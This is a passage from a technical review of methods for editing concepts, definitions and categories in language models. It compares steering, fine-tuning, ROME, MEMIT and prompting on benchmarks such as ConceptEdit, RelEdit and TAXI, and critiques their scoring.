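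Prompting the model to include the concept averaged 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights, averaged 0.615. Mean-difference steering averaged 0.239, and autoencoder features averaged 0.165.

The scoring explains some of the disagreement with Han and colleagues, who mainly measured whether the emotion became stronger. The choice of features also matters. Wu and colleagues took theirs from a public catalogue with automatically generated labels, and they acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features in Gemma-2-9B by matching them to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". The features they selected came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but fell short of prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches from each forum and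 left out rare tags, which made the task easier, and scores for prompting also rose. Their result shows that autoencoder features can steer well for topics the autoencoder has learned clearly, but there may be no good feature for the particular concept someone needs to edit.

Both studies suggest that in-context editing is the best method so far for making a concept appear in a model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

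### The cost of pushing harder

In AxBench, stronger steering made every steering method worse at following instructions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, studied this trade-off and argue that it is the same for steering and for several kinds of weight update. A linear layer in a model computes Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b a fixed vector called the bias. They write every intervention as

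h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only b, LoRA changes only W, and fine-tuning a single layer can change both. They don't test ROME, but its update also fits the formula as a rank-one ΔW.

To measure the trade-off, they pair each prompt with two answers that differ in the concept, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

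preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures how strongly the model favours the concept. Utility is meant to measure whether it still produces a sensible answer, with or without the concept. Suppose a model gives the favourable review a probability of 0.3 and the unfavourable one 0.1. Its preference is log 3, or about 1.1, and its utility is about −0.4. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.19 and 0.01, preference rises to 2.9 but utility falls to −1.4, because the probability of other outputs has risen from 0.6 to 0.8. Some of those outputs might be good reviews in different words, so utility can exaggerate the damage.

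In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the curves had much the same shape for steering, LoRA and fine-tuning one layer. As the strength m increased from zero, preference at first rose almost linearly, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from zero in either direction.

Xu and colleagues explain this geometrically. A trained model's activations stay within a limited region, and the later layers have learned to process only activations from that region. A small change to the activations can alter the concept without leaving the region, but a large one moves them outside it, where the later layers can no longer process them properly. Curves based on this idea fit the data closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. But the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, so many other explanations might fit just as well.

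They also designed a training objective, SPLIT, that rewards preference while keeping both answers probable. On ten AxBench concepts in Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 with a steering vector, 1.64 with LoRA and 1.62 with fine-tuning one layer. A plain mean-difference vector scored 1.06. For this kind of task, how one finds an edit seems to matter much more than whether it goes into the activations or the weights.

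### Making a steering vector permanent

Steering needs extra code whenever the model runs. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, avoid this by turning a steering vector into a permanent change to the weights. They treat each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) and each feed-forward neuron as a separate component with its own output matrix Wᵢ. Each component gets a rank-one update:

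ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ᵢ k̂ᵢᵀ

The vector v̂ᵢ is the steering vector for that layer, scaled to length one, so the edit can change the component's output only along the concept's direction. The vector k̂ᵢ determines which inputs trigger the edit. Sun and colleagues set it to Wᵢᵀvᵢ, also scaled to length one, so that the edit is strongest on inputs that already affect the component's output in that direction.

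The last factor, λᵢ, depends on gᵢ, the cosine of the angle between the steering vector and the component's average output. If the magnitude of gᵢ is below a threshold, λᵢ is zero and the component doesn't change. Above the threshold, λᵢ is proportional to the excess and has the same sign as gᵢ, so the edit strengthens components that promote the behaviour and weakens those that oppose it. With a threshold of 0.2 and a growth factor of 5, components with gᵢ of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 get λᵢ of 1.5, 0 and −0.5.

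Sun and colleagues tested the method on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), on truthfulness and on shortening a model's reasoning. They report average gains of 17.2%, 9.8% and 12.2% respectively over the best steering baseline at equal performance on unrelated tasks. The edits for safety and truthfulness fell mostly on a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length were spread over neurons in many layers. This fits their view that ordinary steering does unnecessary damage by changing everything at once.

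A permanent weight change doesn't guarantee a permanent change in behaviour. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built a direction for brevity into the weights of five models, which cut their average answer from 108 tokens to 61. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instruction data. Three models kept giving short answers, one mostly returned to its original answer length, and one returned completely. Yet across all their experiments, which also covered a second behaviour, fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit's change along the steering direction. Where longer answers returned, fine-tuning had compensated for the edit without removing it, so checking that an edit is still in the weights doesn't show that it still works.

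### Why a stronger concept is not a new definition

Where strength is the goal, as in attempts to make a model's answers less biased, these methods suit the task. A definition edit needs something else, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory that helps to explain why. They describe a model as inferring which concepts c apply to a text x before it produces an output y:

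p(y | x) ∝ Σ p(y | c) p(x | c) p(c)

The last term, p(c), is the model's prior belief that the concept applies. In their account, steering changes this prior, while examples in the prompt supply evidence through p(x | c). They tested the theory on Llama 3.1 with five personas, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, using up to 128 examples in the prompt and steering vectors of different strengths. The theory's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

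The remaining term, p(y | c), describes what follows once a concept applies, and it is the closest thing in the formula to a definition. Steering doesn't change it, so strengthening the concept "publisher" doesn't change what "publisher" means. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test redefinitions, so this is an inference from their theory.

Some of the permanent versions have an even stricter limit. Glass and colleagues note that their method multiplies the amount of a feature already present, so it can't introduce a feature that is absent. Steer2Edit is limited in a similar way, because its choice of inputs ties it to what each component already does.

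One could try to get around this by swapping concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) replaces one concept's direction with another's, which should make the model give the second concept's answer. Replacing "publisher" with "skyscraper" might well produce "very tall building" when someone asks for a definition of "publisher". But this works only if the model already has a direction for the new meaning. The swap could also go too far and become a category edit. If it applied wherever the publisher direction was active, it would probably also affect Victoria University Press, and the model might start describing the press as a building.

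Limiting the swap to the word "publisher" would avoid this, but it would make the method very similar to ROME, which also ties its change to the name. Plain steering isn't tied to a particular word. *WAQS* (2026) builds input-dependent steering into the weights, so the difference between steering and weight editing is getting smaller.

One could also start from a prompt that states the new definition and capture its effect. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) gives a theory of how to combine the temporary changes that a prompt causes at each token into one lasting change to the weights. If this works for definitions, the new meaning would come from the prompt, and the model would have to infer correctly what that meaning implies for every instance.

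## Whether instances follow when a definition is changed

A model that has learned to define "publisher" as "very tall building" should also stop counting Victoria University Press as a publisher. Wang and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, ConceptEdit, was the first to test this, and the models they edited usually failed. RelEdit followed in 2025 with more tests and some much higher scores, but many of those scores are hard to trust because a model can pass most of the tests by answering "yes" to everything.

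### How ConceptEdit works

Wang and colleagues started with 783 classes from DBpedia, a public database that sorts things into a tree of categories. They dropped those without instances, leaving 452 concepts under 22 superclasses. They drew about 20 random instances for each concept and took definitions from Wikidata, another public database, because DBpedia has none.

Each concept gets two replacement definitions, one from a concept in the same superclass and one from a concept in a different superclass. For "military person", the first comes from "jockey" ("someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing") and the second from "settlement" ("place of any size, in which people live"). The superclasses are the top categories of the tree, so they are broad, and "species" includes soldiers, jockeys, and all other people and animals. For superclasses with fewer than five concepts,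 Wang and colleagues borrowed definitions from the whole set, so a few "same superclass" edits probably use a definition from a different superclass.

Some instances don't fit their concept. Those listed for "military person" include an infantry regiment and a civil war. To reduce the effect of these errors, Wang and colleagues checked before editing whether each model classified an instance as a member of the concept. If a model classified none of them as members, they had it generate its own instance.

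Their measure of whether instances follow the definition is called Instance Change. It uses the question "Whether Victoria University Press belongs to category publisher?", and counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

Instance Change = answer before the edit − answer after the edit

An instance scores 1 if it leaves the category, 0 if it stays, and −1 if the model placed it outside the category before the edit and inside it afterwards. The final score is the average, as a percentage.

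Two solved examples precede every question to show the model the format. One of them classifies FrancoAngeli, an Italian press, as a publisher. When "publisher" is the edited concept, this example contradicts the edit.

For the second new measure, Concept Consistency, the edited model writes its own definition of the concept, and GPT-4 compares it with the new and old definitions. The score is 1 if the text is closer to the new definition, −1 if it is closer to the old one, and 0 if it is close to neither. Some of the generated definitions mix the two. In one case, the edit was supposed to redefine "beach volleyball player" as a prospective recipient of an award or position, but the model described someone with the potential to play beach volleyball competitively.

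### New definitions, old instances

Wang and colleagues made one edit at a time and restored the original model after each. These are their results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with definitions from the same superclass. "Prompting" means in-context editing.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 89.60% | 84.53% | 0.66% |
| ROME | 92.46% | 70.92% | 92.75% | 32.74% |
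| MEMIT | 91.18% | 78.47% | 89.89% | 30.75% |
| Prompting | 89.20% | 87.38% | 76.92% | 3.76% |

Nearly all the Instance Change scores in the study are multiples of 1/452, so Wang and colleagues apparently tested one instance per concept. If so, ROME moved 148 of the 452 instances out of their old category, and fine-tuning moved three.

Fine-tuning fails on instances even though the model learns the new definition. It had the best Concept Consistency of the four methods, with 366 definitions closer to the new meaning and 71 closer to the old one. The fine-tuned model could write that a publisher is a very tall building and still classify publishing houses as publishers. This also counts against a later suggestion by Niu and colleagues, who built RelEdit, that models with strong instance scores tend to be the ones that have absorbed the new meaning. They based it on a comparison of ROME, MEMIT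 and prompting that left out fine-tuning.

The difference between fine-tuning and ROME probably comes from what each one changes. Fine-tuning trains a layer to produce certain words after "The definition of publisher is", and that training doesn't reward a different answer to a question about Victoria University Press. ROME changes what the model retrieves at the word "publisher", which also appears in the membership question.

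But ROME's 33% may not mean that a third of the instances followed the definition. An edit that scrambled the model's idea of a publisher would also produce many "no" answers. We could distinguish the two by testing whether the edited model now calls the Empire State Building a publisher, but ConceptEdit doesn't include that test.

The other models did no better. On Mistral-7B, Instance Change was 0% for fine-tuning, 10.62% for ROME and 16.81% for MEMIT. The highest score for any method on any model was 35.62%, for MEMIT on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with definitions from a different superclass. When Ma and colleagues applied ROME edits in sequence, the score had turned negative by the 200th edit.

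### What RelEdit adds

RelEdit keeps the 452 concepts and adds four tests, including the missing one about new instances. Niu and colleagues illustrate the tests with an edit that redefines "island" as "athlete who plays American football".

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instance Change | Does Saba Island belong to the category island? | no |
| Portability | Does Adam Bisnowaty, a football player, belong to the category island? | yes |
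| Instance Locality | Does Salyut 6 belong to the category space station? | same as before |
| Alignment Belong | Does island belong to the superclass species? | yes |
| Alignment Compare | Do island and American football player belong to the same superclass? | yes |

Alignment Compare applies only to edits across superclasses, and Niu and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In the text, they present it as a check that the edited concept has separated from its old siblings, the other concepts under its former superclass, so the correct answer would be "no". But their example asks about the concept that supplied the new definition, and their formula gives a point for "yes". If they scored the test that way, no test in RelEdit checks whether "island" has left its old superclass, "place".

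The example also shows that a name can reveal what something is. A model can guess from its name that Saba Island is an island, whatever the model has learned about the definition.

The next table gives the main results for LLaMA-2-7B. The definitions come from the same superclass except in the last column. The editor MEND trains a small network to turn fine-tuning gradients into weight changes, and MICE is Niu and colleagues' own method.

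| Method | Reliability | Instance Change | Portability | Instance Locality | Alignment Belong | Alignment Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 47.02% | 15.93% | 11.06% | 90.49% | 49.78% | 8.85% |
| MEND | 93.17% | 14.38% | 11.50% | 89.82% | 52.21% | 9.73% |
| ROME | 99.66% | 40.71% | 19.47% | 92.70% | 65.27% | 32.30% |
| MEMIT | 96.86% | 34.07% | 25.66% | 91.15% | 64.82% | 29.65% |
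| Prompting | 89.35% | 6.86% | 38.50% | 89.82% | 84.51% | 93.36% |
| MICE | 92.32% | 18.32% | 45.58% | 93.15% | 86.74% | 94.45% |

Weight editors are best at removing old instances, and methods that put the definition in the prompt are best at adding new ones. No method does both well. Prompting's very high score on Alignment Compare may be partly due to words shared between the prompt and the question, since the prompt defines an island as an athlete who plays American football and the question is about American football players.

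### A model that always says yes

RelEdit reports 0.22% on Instance Change and 98.23% on portability for GPT2-XL edited with MEND. The edited model accepted all but one of the 452 old instances and all but eight of the new ones. The near-zero first score and near-perfect second score are both what one would expect from a model that says "yes" regardless of the instance.

A model that says "yes" to everything also does well on the other tests. "Yes" is the correct answer for Alignment Belong, and a model that says "yes" both before and after the edit gets full marks for Instance Locality. MEND scored 93.81% and 98.67% on these two tests. The filter for unfamiliar instances doesn't help, because a model that accepts everything passes it too.

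On edits within a superclass, a model that always said "yes" would score 0%, 100%, 100% and 100% on the four relational tests, an average of 75%. None of the 24 combinations of model and method in RelEdit's main table reaches that average, though MICE on GPT-J comes close with 74.4%. Averages therefore provide very little information here, and so does a high portability score without the matching Instance Change score.

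It is more informative to compare how often the edited model accepts old instances with how often it accepts new ones. Since RelEdit's Instance Change is the share of old instances that the model rejects, subtracting it from 100% gives the share it accepts. For LLaMA-2-7B, the acceptance rates are:

| Method | Old instances, same superclass | New instances, same superclass | Old instances, different superclass | New instances, different superclass |
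|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84% | 11% | 85% | 4% |
| MEND | 86% | 12% | 86% | 4% |
| ROME | 59% | 19% | 56% | 12% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 26% | 60% | 20% |
| Prompting | 93% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| MICE | 82% | 46% | 87% | 36% |
| A complete edit | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With every editing method, LLaMA-2-7B accepts the old instances more often than the new ones. After a ROME edit across superclasses, it still counts 56% of real islands as islands, but only 12% of football players. ROME seems to weaken the old category much more than it establishes the new one.

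In GPT2-XL, by contrast, every method except MICE leaves the two acceptance rates within three points of each other, so the model hardly distinguishes publishers from skyscrapers. Its Instance Change scores may only measure how often an edit makes it answer "no".

Neither benchmark's main table includes scores for the unedited model, which would show how much of each score the edit caused. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a more useful breakdown for edits to single cultural concepts in models that process images and text, counting how many answers to portability questions the edits corrected, damaged or left unchanged. The vast majority were unchanged, and the low portability scores mostly reflected gaps the models already had. A similar count for RelEdit would show whether the edit contributed to GPT2-XL's 98%.

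### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Some scores differ between ConceptEdit and RelEdit even where the edits appear to be the same. ROME on GPT-J has identical reliability, generalization and locality scores in both papers, but its Instance Change score is 14.16% in one and 32.74% in the other.

The difference arises because Niu and colleagues dropped the pre-edit answer from the formula and defined Instance Change as 1 minus the post-edit answer. On GPT-J, the scores for ROME, MEMIT and prompting all rise by 18.6 points, or 84 of 452 instances. GPT-J presumably rejected those 84 before the edit, and RelEdit's formula counts them as successes if the model still rejects them. Prompting scored −18.14% on GPT-J under the original formula because the model accepted instances after the edit that it had rejected before, and the same behaviour scores 0.44% under the new formula.

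The results for fine-tuning differ for another reason. On LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuning reached 100% reliability and 0.66% Instance Change in ConceptEdit, but 47.02% and 15.93% in RelEdit. Wang and colleagues used the chat version of the model and Niu and colleagues used the base version, but this can't be the main cause, because both teams also tested fine-tuning on the same version of Mistral-7B, where its reliability was 100% in one paper and 36.12% in the other.

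ConceptEdit and RelEdit used different kinds of fine-tuning. For ConceptEdit, Wang and colleagues trained one layer until the model produced the new definition. For RelEdit, Niu and colleagues tightly limited how far the weights could move, and as a result the model often failed to learn the definition. Of the two, only ConceptEdit's fine-tuning scores can therefore show whether instances follow a definition that the model has learned. On LLaMA-2 and Mistral, the instances almost never did.

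### How good is MICE?

MICE leaves the model's weights alone and stores every edited definition in an external memory. Suppose the memory holds the newer definition of "gender", which has a psychological side, and someone asks whether gender belongs to the category psychology. MICE proceeds as follows:

1. The model picks out the concepts in the question, here "gender" and "psychology", and writes a tentative definition of each.
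2. A retrieval program searches the memory for the edited concept whose name is closest to each of them.
3. The model checks whether the stored definition contradicts its own. For "gender" it does, so the stored definition replaces the tentative one. Nobody has edited "psychology", so the model keeps its own definition.
4. The model answers the original question with both definitions in front of it.

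Unlike plain prompting, MICE finds the relevant edit by itself and spells out the meaning of the other concept in the question. It needs no access to the weights, so it can work with models that only their developers can modify.

Niu and colleagues say that MICE gets the best scores on their benchmark, but it never has the best Instance Change score across four models and two kinds of edit. On LLaMA-2-7B, it scores 18.32% on Instance Change and ROME scores 40.71%. MICE does have the best portability on that model, with 45.58% to ROME's 19.47%. Plain prompting also sometimes scores higher than MICE, as it does on Alignment Belong for LLaMA-2-7B edits across superclasses (79.42% to 75.32%).

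MICE and ROME are closer on acceptance rates than on either of these scores. When the new definition comes from the same superclass, which is the easier case, MICE does slightly better, leaving LLaMA-2-7B favouring old instances by 36 points, compared with 40 for ROME. When the definition comes from a different superclass, MICE does worse, with a gap of 51 points, compared with 44 for ROME and 39 for MEMIT.

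MICE works best on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which accept new instances 11 to 15 points more often than old ones. These are the two oldest models in the test, although Niu and colleagues conclude that MICE works particularly well on strong models. No other method makes any model accept new instances clearly more often than old ones. With MICE, Mistral-7B accepts at least 93% of both old and new instances, which is close to always answering "yes".

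The other methods' relational scores are multiples of 1/452, as one would expect from 452 yes-or-no questions, but most of MICE's are not. MICE's scores may come from a different sample or from averaging several runs, so small differences between MICE and the other methods don't mean much.

### Do edits within a superclass spread better?

Niu and colleagues found that edits spread further when the new definition comes from the same superclass. In averages over four methods on Mistral-7B, the largest difference was in Alignment Belong, at 91.10% within a superclass and 77.65% across superclasses. The researchers suggest that the model already represents concepts in the same superclass close together, so an update to one can reach related concepts more easily.

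This difference would probably appear even if the edits had no effect. Alignment Belong tests whether the model places a concept in the superclass of its new definition. Changing the definition of "soldier" to that of "jockey" keeps the concept under "species", so the right answer is "yes" before and after the edit. Changing "island" to "athlete" moves the concept from "place" to "species", so the model has to change its answer.

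Instance Change, which does require a change, shows no such advantage. It averages 7.0% within a superclass and 7.1% across superclasses over the same four methods. For ROME on LLaMA-2-7B, it is slightly higher across superclasses (43.81% versus 40.71%).

Portability on Mistral-7B is higher for edits within a superclass (73.6%) than for edits across superclasses (66.9%). The edit may not explain this gap, because even an unedited model might accept a jockey as a military person more readily than it would accept a town as one. Wang and colleagues also found that models wrote the new definition more successfully when it came from the same superclass. This is better evidence, and it suggests that a related definition is easier to learn, but these results don't show that its consequences spread further.

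Wang and colleagues also compared concepts at the bottom of the DBpedia tree with those in the middle. Some methods did slightly better on the lowest concepts, but the difference was too small to matter.

### Why instances lag behind

Tests so far suggest that a model can store a category's definition separately from its membership. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside LLaMA-2-7B-Chat using causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had used for facts. They traced three kinds of prompt about publishers, covering what type of thing an instance is, the definition of a publisher, and whether the instance is a publisher.

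When the model identified the type of an instance, feed-forward blocks mattered most early and attention mattered most late. When it handled the definition, both mattered early. When the prompt contained the instance and the concept together, the most important attention layers were among the first ten of 32. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why ROME and MEMIT, which change only feed-forward blocks, are better at rewriting definitions than at changing which instances belong to a concept.

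The evidence for this is thin because the main analysis covers a single concept, and later work has shown that causal tracing poorly predicts where edits succeed. But *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar doubt about editing rules. It questions the assumption behind ROME and MEMIT that changing one layer, or a small block of neighbouring layers, is enough, pointing out that a model holds a rule in several forms. A definition and a list of members could be two such forms of the same concept.

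### Writing the instances in

If instances don't follow a changed definition, an editor can add them explicitly. Niu and colleagues tried this with MEMIT on LLaMA-2-7B. They asked a language model to name the concept described by the new definition and list some of its instances, then used the answers to add three or five extra edits to the same batch as the definition edit. Instance Change and portability improved, especially for edits across superclasses, and five extra edits helped slightly more than three, but Alignment Compare fell a little.

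ConKE applies the same idea to common sense on a much larger scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CONKE*, wanted to correct a model's mistaken assumptions about everyday events, which are too numerous for people to check by hand. (The published abstract of *ConKE* (2025) calls the system "ConceptEdit", but it has nothing to do with the benchmark.)

ConKE has the model complete a statement about an everyday event, such as its likely effect. A second model, VERA, scores the statement's plausibility from 0 to 1, and any statement below 0.5 becomes a candidate for editing. GPT-4o then replaces the specific things in the statement with more general concepts and fills in new examples of those concepts, so a correction about one event can produce corrections for many similar ones. The process yielded about 160,000 statements, which Zhang and colleagues used to edit four models with ROME,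 MEMIT and GRACE, which stores edits in an external dictionary.

The edited models completed new events more plausibly, as rated by VERA and two human experts. The best edited model also scored higher than its unedited version on five question-answering benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues removed the steps that generalize and add examples, plausibility scores fell for models edited with MEMIT.

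These results suggest that concept-level editing can be useful in practice, but they have two weaknesses. VERA both selects what to correct and scores the outcome, so an edit could succeed by matching what VERA tends to score highly. Expert review only partly guards against this, because the experts judged a sample of 200 statements and their acceptance rate covers those that VERA had already approved. The comparison without generalization is also hard to interpret, because removing the generalization steps also removes a large amount of editing data. A fair test would compare ConKE with editing on an equally large set of ungeneralized corrections.

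ConKE also doesn't show that instances follow a concept edit. It writes abstract statements and examples into the model together, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the abstract statements alone would have changed the examples. Its success is compatible with the failures on ConceptEdit. Adding the examples directly may even be a sensible response to those failures, but it means no longer relying on one edit to replace many.

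### Results on newer models

The models in the main tables of ConceptEdit and RelEdit date from 2019 to 2023, so they are very old by late-2026 standards. Niu and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison that includes Qwen2, from 2024. With ROME and definitions from the same superclass, Instance Change fell from 30.31% in the Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 18.81% in the one with 7 billion, and portability fell from 55.09% to 49.56%. These results don't support the conclusion they draw from the comparison, that larger models tend to do better on the instance tests. The larger model may simply have encoded the original categories more strongly.

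Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report more recent results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*. The main results cover only reliability, generalization and locality, so they don't show whether instances follow a changed definition. The paper's editor, MOSE, multiplies a weight matrix by a rotation instead of adding an update to it. After 4,000 sequential edits with definitions from ConceptEdit, its reliability was 78.6% on Llama 3 and 80.1% on Qwen2.5, compared with 98.9% and 99.8% after the same number of fact edits. Definitions are evidently still harder to edit than facts. ConceptEdit has only 452 concepts, so the 4,000 edits must have reused many of them unless the team created more.

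*Inverse Scaling* (2023) provides indirect evidence about redefinitions in prompts. One of its tasks redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models of the time tended to do worse, and in more than half of the model families, the largest model scored at or below chance. A plausible reason is that larger models are more strongly biased toward the usual meaning, which would also help to explain prompting's low Instance Change scores. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) ran this task and eight others on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Longer reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Newer models may therefore handle redefinitions in a prompt better, although naming the first digit of 462 is much easier than working out which things now count as publishers.

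A better test of newer models would also go beyond yes-or-no questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures whether a model applies a concept the same way when it generates an answer and when it later judges that answer. After an edit to "publisher", one could ask the model to name five publishers and then ask in a separate conversation whether each of them is one. A model that always says "yes" would pass the second step, but its list would show which meaning it was using. The list would have to contain skyscrapers, because an unedited model that named five publishing houses and accepted all five would also be consistent.

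## Whether properties and higher categories follow when a category is changed

After an edit that changes a cobra's category to dog, the model has to infer that the cobra barks and, since dogs are mammals, that it is a mammal. Models get some of these inferences right, but far fewer than people do, and their correct inferences don't always depend on the edited category as expected.

### Which properties should change

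Powell and colleagues wrote the TAXI benchmark by hand. It covers 41 everyday categories in six groups (animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments), with 164 subjects and 183 properties. Each of its 976 edits moves a subject to another category in the same group, so a cobra can become a dog but not a trumpet.

Let p(c) be the properties of the old category and p(c*) those of the new one. TAXI scores two sets of properties separately:

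- **Consistency** is the share of correct answers about properties that only the new category has, p(c*) \ p(c). These should change.
- **Invariance** is the share of correct answers about properties that both categories have, p(c*) ∩ p(c). These should stay.

If the cobra is changed to a fish, it should gain fins and live in water, and it should still have scales and hatch from an egg. If it is changed to a dog, none of the properties TAXI lists for snakes still apply, so every question about the edit counts towards consistency. TAXI has no questions about properties specific to cobras, such as their venom, which neither category determines.

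The published lists have some gaps. They include "is a mammal" for dogs and cows but not for cats, so the formula counts a Siamese cat as a mammal only after an edit changes its category to dog or cow. A model could then get credit for a change by giving an answer that was already correct before the edit.

The questions are multiple choice, so random guessing would score about 0.25. For example, after an edit that makes a Siamese a dog, the model chooses "bark", "chirp", "meow" or "moo" to complete "A sound a Siamese makes is". The options always include the answer that was right before the edit.

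### How far the properties followed

Powell and colleagues edited Llama-2 7B with fine-tuning, with ROME, and in context by putting "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog" before the question.

| | Edit success | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| ROME | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| In-context editing | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
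| People | – | 0.86 | 0.91 |

After fine-tuning, the model classified a cobra as a kind of dog, but its answers about the cobra's new properties were no better than chance. Fine-tuning had failed in the same way on definitions. Chance was still an improvement, because the unedited model chose the old answers and so scored below chance.

ROME and in-context editing did much better, though both still missed more than half of the properties that should have changed. ROME's score is low partly because many of its edits failed. If those edits scored 0.14, like the unedited model, the successful ones must have averaged about 0.51, slightly more than in-context editing.

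Invariance scores are high for every method, but the unedited model already scored 0.78. Fine-tuning and ROME both lowered the score slightly, while in-context editing raised it to 0.91, probably because the prompt names a category that has the property being tested. Invariance therefore measures whether the answer is correct after the edit, even if the edit changed it.

Powell and colleagues also report that rare subjects, such as a Pekingese, are easier to edit than common ones, such as a Labrador. With ROME, consistency was 0.45 for rare subjects and 0.40 for common ones. But the effect is small, since the gap was already 0.02 in the unedited model and was only 0.01 with in-context editing.

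Reversing the question made a much larger difference. When the model had to complete "One type of dog is a", it gave the edited subject only 10% of the time after ROME and 5% after fine-tuning. ROME ties its change to the subject's name, which here doesn't appear until the answer. In-context editing scored 100% on all the reversed questions, including those about properties. Powell and colleagues suspect that the model was repeating a name it had seen in the prompt, since it scored higher than people did on the ordinary questions.

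### What the human study shows

Nineteen people in the United States each answered 100 questions drawn from a sample of TAXI's edits. They gave the intended answer 86.8% of the time, and the best participant gave it on 95 questions. Most people can evidently work out the answers, which matters because the benchmark's premises are absurd. Participants typically took about ten minutes, or six seconds a question, so some of their errors may reflect haste.

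The participants imagined that a cobra is a dog but didn't come to believe it, so their task is comparable to in-context editing but not to a change in the weights. The study therefore doesn't show that people revise their beliefs twice as well as an edited model. The instructions also told participants that a thing inherits the properties of its imagined category, with the example of a parrot that becomes a fish and so has scales and swims. The model's prompt contained no such rule. Powell and colleagues call the two tasks identical, but this difference could explain part of the gap between 0.47 and 0.86. Giving the model the same instructions would be an easy way to check.

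Models newer than Llama-2 might also narrow the gap when the change is made in the prompt, but we couldn't infer from that whether weight edits had improved.

### Category or resemblance

TAXI's scoring assumes that a thing's category determines its properties. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) question this assumption in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They asked four models questions about invented properties, such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Since "daxable" means nothing, the models can't answer from memory.

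The models' answers mostly matched category membership, with "yes" for members and "no" for non-members in 79% to 90% of cases. But the models were also more likely to answer "yes" when the two things resembled each other. The correlation with a measure of resemblance based on human judgements was between 0.59 and 0.68.

Rodriguez and colleagues then searched the activations for the part that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". They found directions for it, and copying the content of these directions from one prompt to another changed the answer as expected in 80% to 85% of cases. The rate fell to between 63% and 67% on pairs where category and resemblance conflict, as with bees and birds, since bees resemble birds but aren't birds. The models seem to have mixed information about category with information about resemblance.

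An edited cobra is an extreme case of this conflict. The edit classifies it as a dog, but everything else the model has learned about cobras still resembles what it has learned about snakes. A model that uses both category and similarity might reasonably not predict that the cobra barks. This could explain the low consistency scores, but Rodriguez and colleagues didn't test edited models. If this explanation is right, an editor would have to change what a cobra resembles as well as how it is classified.

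### Learning a category from its properties

One could instead teach a model the new properties and let it infer the category. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Latent Taxonomies* with eight invented entities arranged in a tree, where entities on the same branch shared more properties. They mixed sentences about these properties into the training data of small models and never mentioned the categories.

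The models learned the tree. When one entity had an extra property, they gave that property a higher probability for the entity's nearest relative than they gave properties from other branches. This preference disappeared without the shared properties.

Sobotka and colleagues then kept the names, regrouped the entities and trained the models again. The old grouping gradually faded, but the new one never became as strong as it did in models that had no earlier grouping. Putting a conflicting grouping in the prompt worked better than retraining. With more examples, the model began to generalize by the prompt's grouping instead of the one in its weights. In-context editing had a similar but much smaller advantage on TAXI.

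With the same amount of training data, larger models generalized less along the tree. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize each fact so quickly that they don't have to use the categories. The trend may not hold for today's largest models, since the largest one tested had 7 billion parameters and a clean tree of eight entities is far simpler than the animal kingdom.

### Mapping a thing to its parent category

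TAXI tests properties but not the broader categories above the new one. RelEdit tests the superclass after a definition edit, but only one level up. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, examine as many as three levels up. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, works on activations, so it is a form of steering, but it has the same aim as a category edit.

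They call a thing the child and its category the parent, so the city of Tiberias is a child of Israel. The method takes the child's activation s at the last token of its name in a middle layer (layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). It takes the parent's activation o from a later layer (layer 21), averaged over the tokens of the parent's name. The model's own computation from s to o is complicated, but a linear map can approximate it:

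o ≈ Ws + b

To find W, Sakata and colleagues measure how small changes in s affect o, and average the result over eight examples. They fit a separate map for each subject area and each level of the hierarchy.

They then run the map backwards. For each parent c, they compute

v_c = average of W†(o − b), scaled to length one

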